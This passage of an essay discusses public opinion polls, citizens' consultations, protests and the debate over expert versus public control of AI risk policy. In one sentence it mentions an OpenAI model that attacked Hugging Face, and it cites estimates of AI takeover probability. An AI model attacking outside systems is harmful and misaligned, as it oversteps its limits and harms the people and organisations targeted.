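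Zhang and Dafoe also tested how several messages affected opinion. Information about the risks of an arms race with China slightly reduced support for spending more on military AI, but a message about AI's threat to humanity had no effect on policy preferences. The second result is modest evidence against the fear that talk of extinction easily wins support for exceptional measures, although a short text in a questionnaire is much weaker than months of speeches by a president.

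Americans had become more worried about AI by 2025. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, collected several polls in his mid-2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. In YouGov's polls, the share who expected AI to harm society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025. In another YouGov poll that June, 43 per cent were concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Yet when Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, only about 1 per cent mentioned AI. In a 2025 Seismic poll, cited in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, existential risk ranked last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group.

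The Future of Life Institute published its own survey of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. Sixty-four per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation. The 64 per cent figure combines two different positions, and the institute campaigns for a ban. Even so, very few people in any of these surveys wanted to leave the matter to the companies.

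### Consulting people about AI rules

The best-known experiments in consultation come from AI companies and specialists in public participation, not from the institutes that study existential risk. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public propose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI.

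Participants submitted 1,127 statements online and cast 38,252 votes on one another's suggestions. The researchers then removed duplicates, insults and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because chatbots at the time had no way to do so. Some AI systems can now send messages and use other software, so this is a real policy question on which people might want a say.

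To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues used software to sort participants into two groups by opinion. For each statement, they estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller group would score only 0.5. This method stops a majority from imposing its views on a minority, but it also removes the most disputed questions, where it often matters most who decides.

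The researchers trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as race and gender, and did equally well at mathematics and language. It tended to reframe contentious topics positively instead of refusing to answer. But this was an experiment, and Anthropic did not have to use the rules in its products. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

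OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise involving about 1,000 people in 19 countries. A third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. They didn't comment directly on the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

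The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how well the rulebook matched public opinion, because the AI model had already been trained on human preference data. OpenAI's reviewers adopted some of the changes prompted by the disagreements, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether participants would have recognised the proposals as their own.

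In both exercises, people could say how a chatbot should answer but not whether the company should build a more powerful one. This limit might suit a company. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) argues that the public should set values and priorities while experts put them into practice. Rose, who works at IBM and previously worked at Meta, expects this to reduce anxiety about AI and increase its adoption. A consultation meant to make people more comfortable with a technology is unlikely to ask whether they want it at all.

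Deliberative polls let people learn about a subject before they give a final opinion. A sample of citizens answers questions, reads balanced material, discusses it with each other and with experts, and then answers again. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers a poll in October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered Colorado's law on automated decisions. The researchers compared their views with those of control groups. A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum that involved Meta, Microsoft and four other companies, according to Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI). Legislators and companies could learn from the results but did not have to follow them. Colorado had repealed and replaced its law by June 2026.

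### Who has given the public power

Companies sometimes say they are "democratising" AI when they make it cheap or free. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) distinguishes this from democracy. Someone who downloads a free model can use it but has no vote on whether the company trains its successor.

Experts often favour sharing power but doubt that it will happen. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues questioned 29 European specialists in 2024, most of them from universities, think tanks and European Union institutions. The specialists considered more citizen participation desirable but less probable. Some worked for the European Commission or Parliament, which would have to set up citizens' panels. If such officials do nothing because they think panels are unlikely, their prediction will come true.

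Several groups now want permanent institutions for public participation. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that recommends a standing assembly of randomly selected citizens to advise the British government. The report cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60 per cent of British adults felt they had no meaningful input on government decisions about AI. The institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, supports Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring citizens' deliberation into international AI governance.

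An assembly doesn't necessarily have power, even if a government promises to listen. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate as a good example of citizens turning a long-term target into concrete policies. President Macron promised in 2020 to pass on its proposals "without filter", but his government then weakened or dropped many of them. For now, people have binding power over AI mainly through elections, and the legislators they elect may know little about the subject.

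### From open letters to street protests

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but none of the leading companies paused. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It attracted attention because of its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but it did not commit them to any action.

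The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 gave the public a larger role by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable. More than 100,000 people signed, including political opponents such as Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

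The statement makes public consent a condition for a major decision about AI, which Bostrom's early papers did not do. But it doesn't specify how to measure consent, whether through polls, parliaments or referendums, or in which countries. It also requires consent only for lifting the ban, not for imposing it. Its supporters can reply that people could reverse a ban they disliked, but creating superintelligence may be irreversible. That is a good reason to demand more consent for building superintelligence than for banning it, though a long ban would also burden people who never agreed to it.

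PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises volunteers to demand an international pause. Protests became more frequent in 2026 but stayed small. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* covers the marches in London. Transformer gives the figures for San Francisco in March, rf-news' *San Francisco* gives those for July, and Enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race* gives those for November.

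| Protest in 2026 | Size | Main demand or concern |
|---|---|---|
| London, February | More than 300 | Heads of AI companies should publicly support a pause |
| San Francisco, March | A few dozen to a couple of hundred | Companies should agree to pause if all the others do |
| San Francisco, July | About 350 | Superintelligence, and job losses from current AI |
| San Francisco, November | About 150 | A treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence |
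| London, November | Hundreds | A pause and stricter regulation |

The July march was the largest protest against AI development in American history, according to rf-news. In November, the organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities before a meeting between Trump and Xi. The protesters were unrepresentative of the public. Transformer describes the crowd in March as mostly men and nearly all white.

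### Political will and a broader base

Segerie argues that the field already knows enough to reduce the danger and that the main problem is that nobody applies what it knows. For example, researchers have for years recommended compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and the American government's AI plan mentioned it, but no law requires it. Segerie quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a strong international agreement could cut the chance of an AI takeover from about 45 per cent to 7 per cent. Greenblatt later changed the second figure to about 19 per cent. These are one person's estimates, but they show how much of the possible improvement he expects from politics.

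Segerie also thinks the field spends its effort badly, and would prefer equal numbers of researchers and advocates, or even three advocates for every researcher. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for each advocate, according to a 2025 count by Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, mainly by job title. He left out the ten people at his own organisation, an advocacy group that was running out of money. Adding them as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. The imbalance is large, though the estimate is rough and leaves out the advocacy that researchers do.

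This advocacy mostly targets influential people rather than the public. Segerie wants to convince the 100 to 1,000 people with the most influence over AI policy, such as ministers, advisers and leading journalists, and writes that most of them have probably never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. There is a good case for trying, since 84 of the 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry and only 12 were with civil society. More advocates would make policymakers less dependent on companies, but the same small group would still make the decisions.

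Segerie's evidence from the United Nations also has more than one interpretation. Of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI, only one used the word "takeover". A reader who checked the submissions with an AI model found that 108, or 7 per cent, raised similar concerns in other words. Segerie replied that only about ten discussed extinction or something comparable, and attributed the low number to self-censorship and a lack of awareness. But some organisations may have considered extinction and still given priority to other problems, and anyone who wants the public to decide has to accept that answer too.

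The self-censorship is itself a problem for democracy, because people can't judge whether a policy is worth its drawbacks if its supporters hide the main reason for it. Segerie describes about ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, preparing a joint submission that named no specific danger because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign.

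Transformer calls for a much broader movement. It argues that AI safety advocates kept the public out for years and left others to respond to popular anger about AI. Parents, workers and people who live near data centres could supply votes and numbers that researchers don't have. The article cites interviews with 17 experts and says their biggest complaints about the field were overly theoretical argument and insularity. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the original account of the interviews, says the experts reached no consensus about the field's mistakes.

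A coalition needs a common aim. A researcher quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* says the climate movement's many tactics work together because its members all want to slow and reverse climate change. People worried about AI don't share an aim in this way. Wage insurance might satisfy someone who fears losing a job, but it would do nothing about superintelligence, and a ban on superintelligence would leave current automation in place. A reader whose response Transformer published similarly objected that losing control of an AI system is not an extension of losing a job.

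Campaigners could deal with this by bargaining, so that each group supports the others' demands. This is ordinary politics, but AI safety organisations would have to give up some control over the agenda. By contrast, John Sherman, who runs a campaign group, told Transformer that advocates should take "side roads" to reach existential risk. If that goal is fixed in advance, workers and parents are supporting a decision that others made.

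### The case for relying on experts

Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* makes the fullest case against mass campaigning, arguing that useful policies change too quickly for a popular movement. If campaigners had built one around stopping at GPT-4's level, as the 2023 letter proposed, their demand would soon have become unworkable. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and switch from seat belts to speed limits when the evidence changes, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen. The leaders of an AI safety movement would therefore struggle to explain a change of course, and members with more popular causes could take over.

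Leicht also thinks organised support may count for less than spontaneous support. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht believes that public opposition helped because politicians thought it was genuine, and that they would have discounted it if wealthy donors had created it. This matters to anyone who objects to rule by a few experts, because a movement that the same donors fund and direct would only make the experts look more representative.

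Protesters can also damage the reputation of researchers who share their concerns. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online chat group, and PauseAI condemned the attack. A year earlier, the Center for AI Safety had parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, because he had talked on a podcast about burning down AI laboratories, a remark he said he regretted. Transformer replies that organised politics gives angry people a peaceful outlet, and that decades of climate campaigning have not led to similar attacks on oil executives. Leicht prefers narrower groups, such as the youth organisation Encode, that speak for particular people on particular issues.

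Experts have advantages in an emergency. An assembly that meets for several weekends could not have decided how to contain the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face. Evaluators also can't publish instructions for getting past a model's safeguards. Publicity can speed up a race, as when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But OpenAI's founders were wealthy, well-informed technologists, so the example is a better argument against alerting investors than against alerting voters.

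It is harder to show that experts have better judgment about where AI is going. In the 2018 survey, the typical respondent gave a 54 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028. In a survey published around the same time, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better than people within about 45 years. The definitions differ, and many respondents were surely guessing, but progress since then has made the public's answer look less naive.

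Urgency, secrecy and technical difficulty are reasons for experts to run tests, investigate incidents and write detailed rules, but they don't overturn Chauncey Starr's principle that society should decide how much risk to accept. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* describes assemblies as exceptionally well suited to that question, because it depends on values and leaves time for discussion. Some of the evidence would be secret, but courts already let jurors hear sensitive evidence in closed sessions.

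A legislature could ask a randomly selected assembly to set an acceptable level of risk, and require a public vote in parliament before a regulator departed from it. Existential-risk organisations could use such assemblies without waiting for a law. MIRI, for example, could present the limits on AI research in its draft treaty to an assembly that also hears from opponents, and promise in advance to revise the treaty if the assembly rejects them. None of the field's main organisations appears to have made such a promise.
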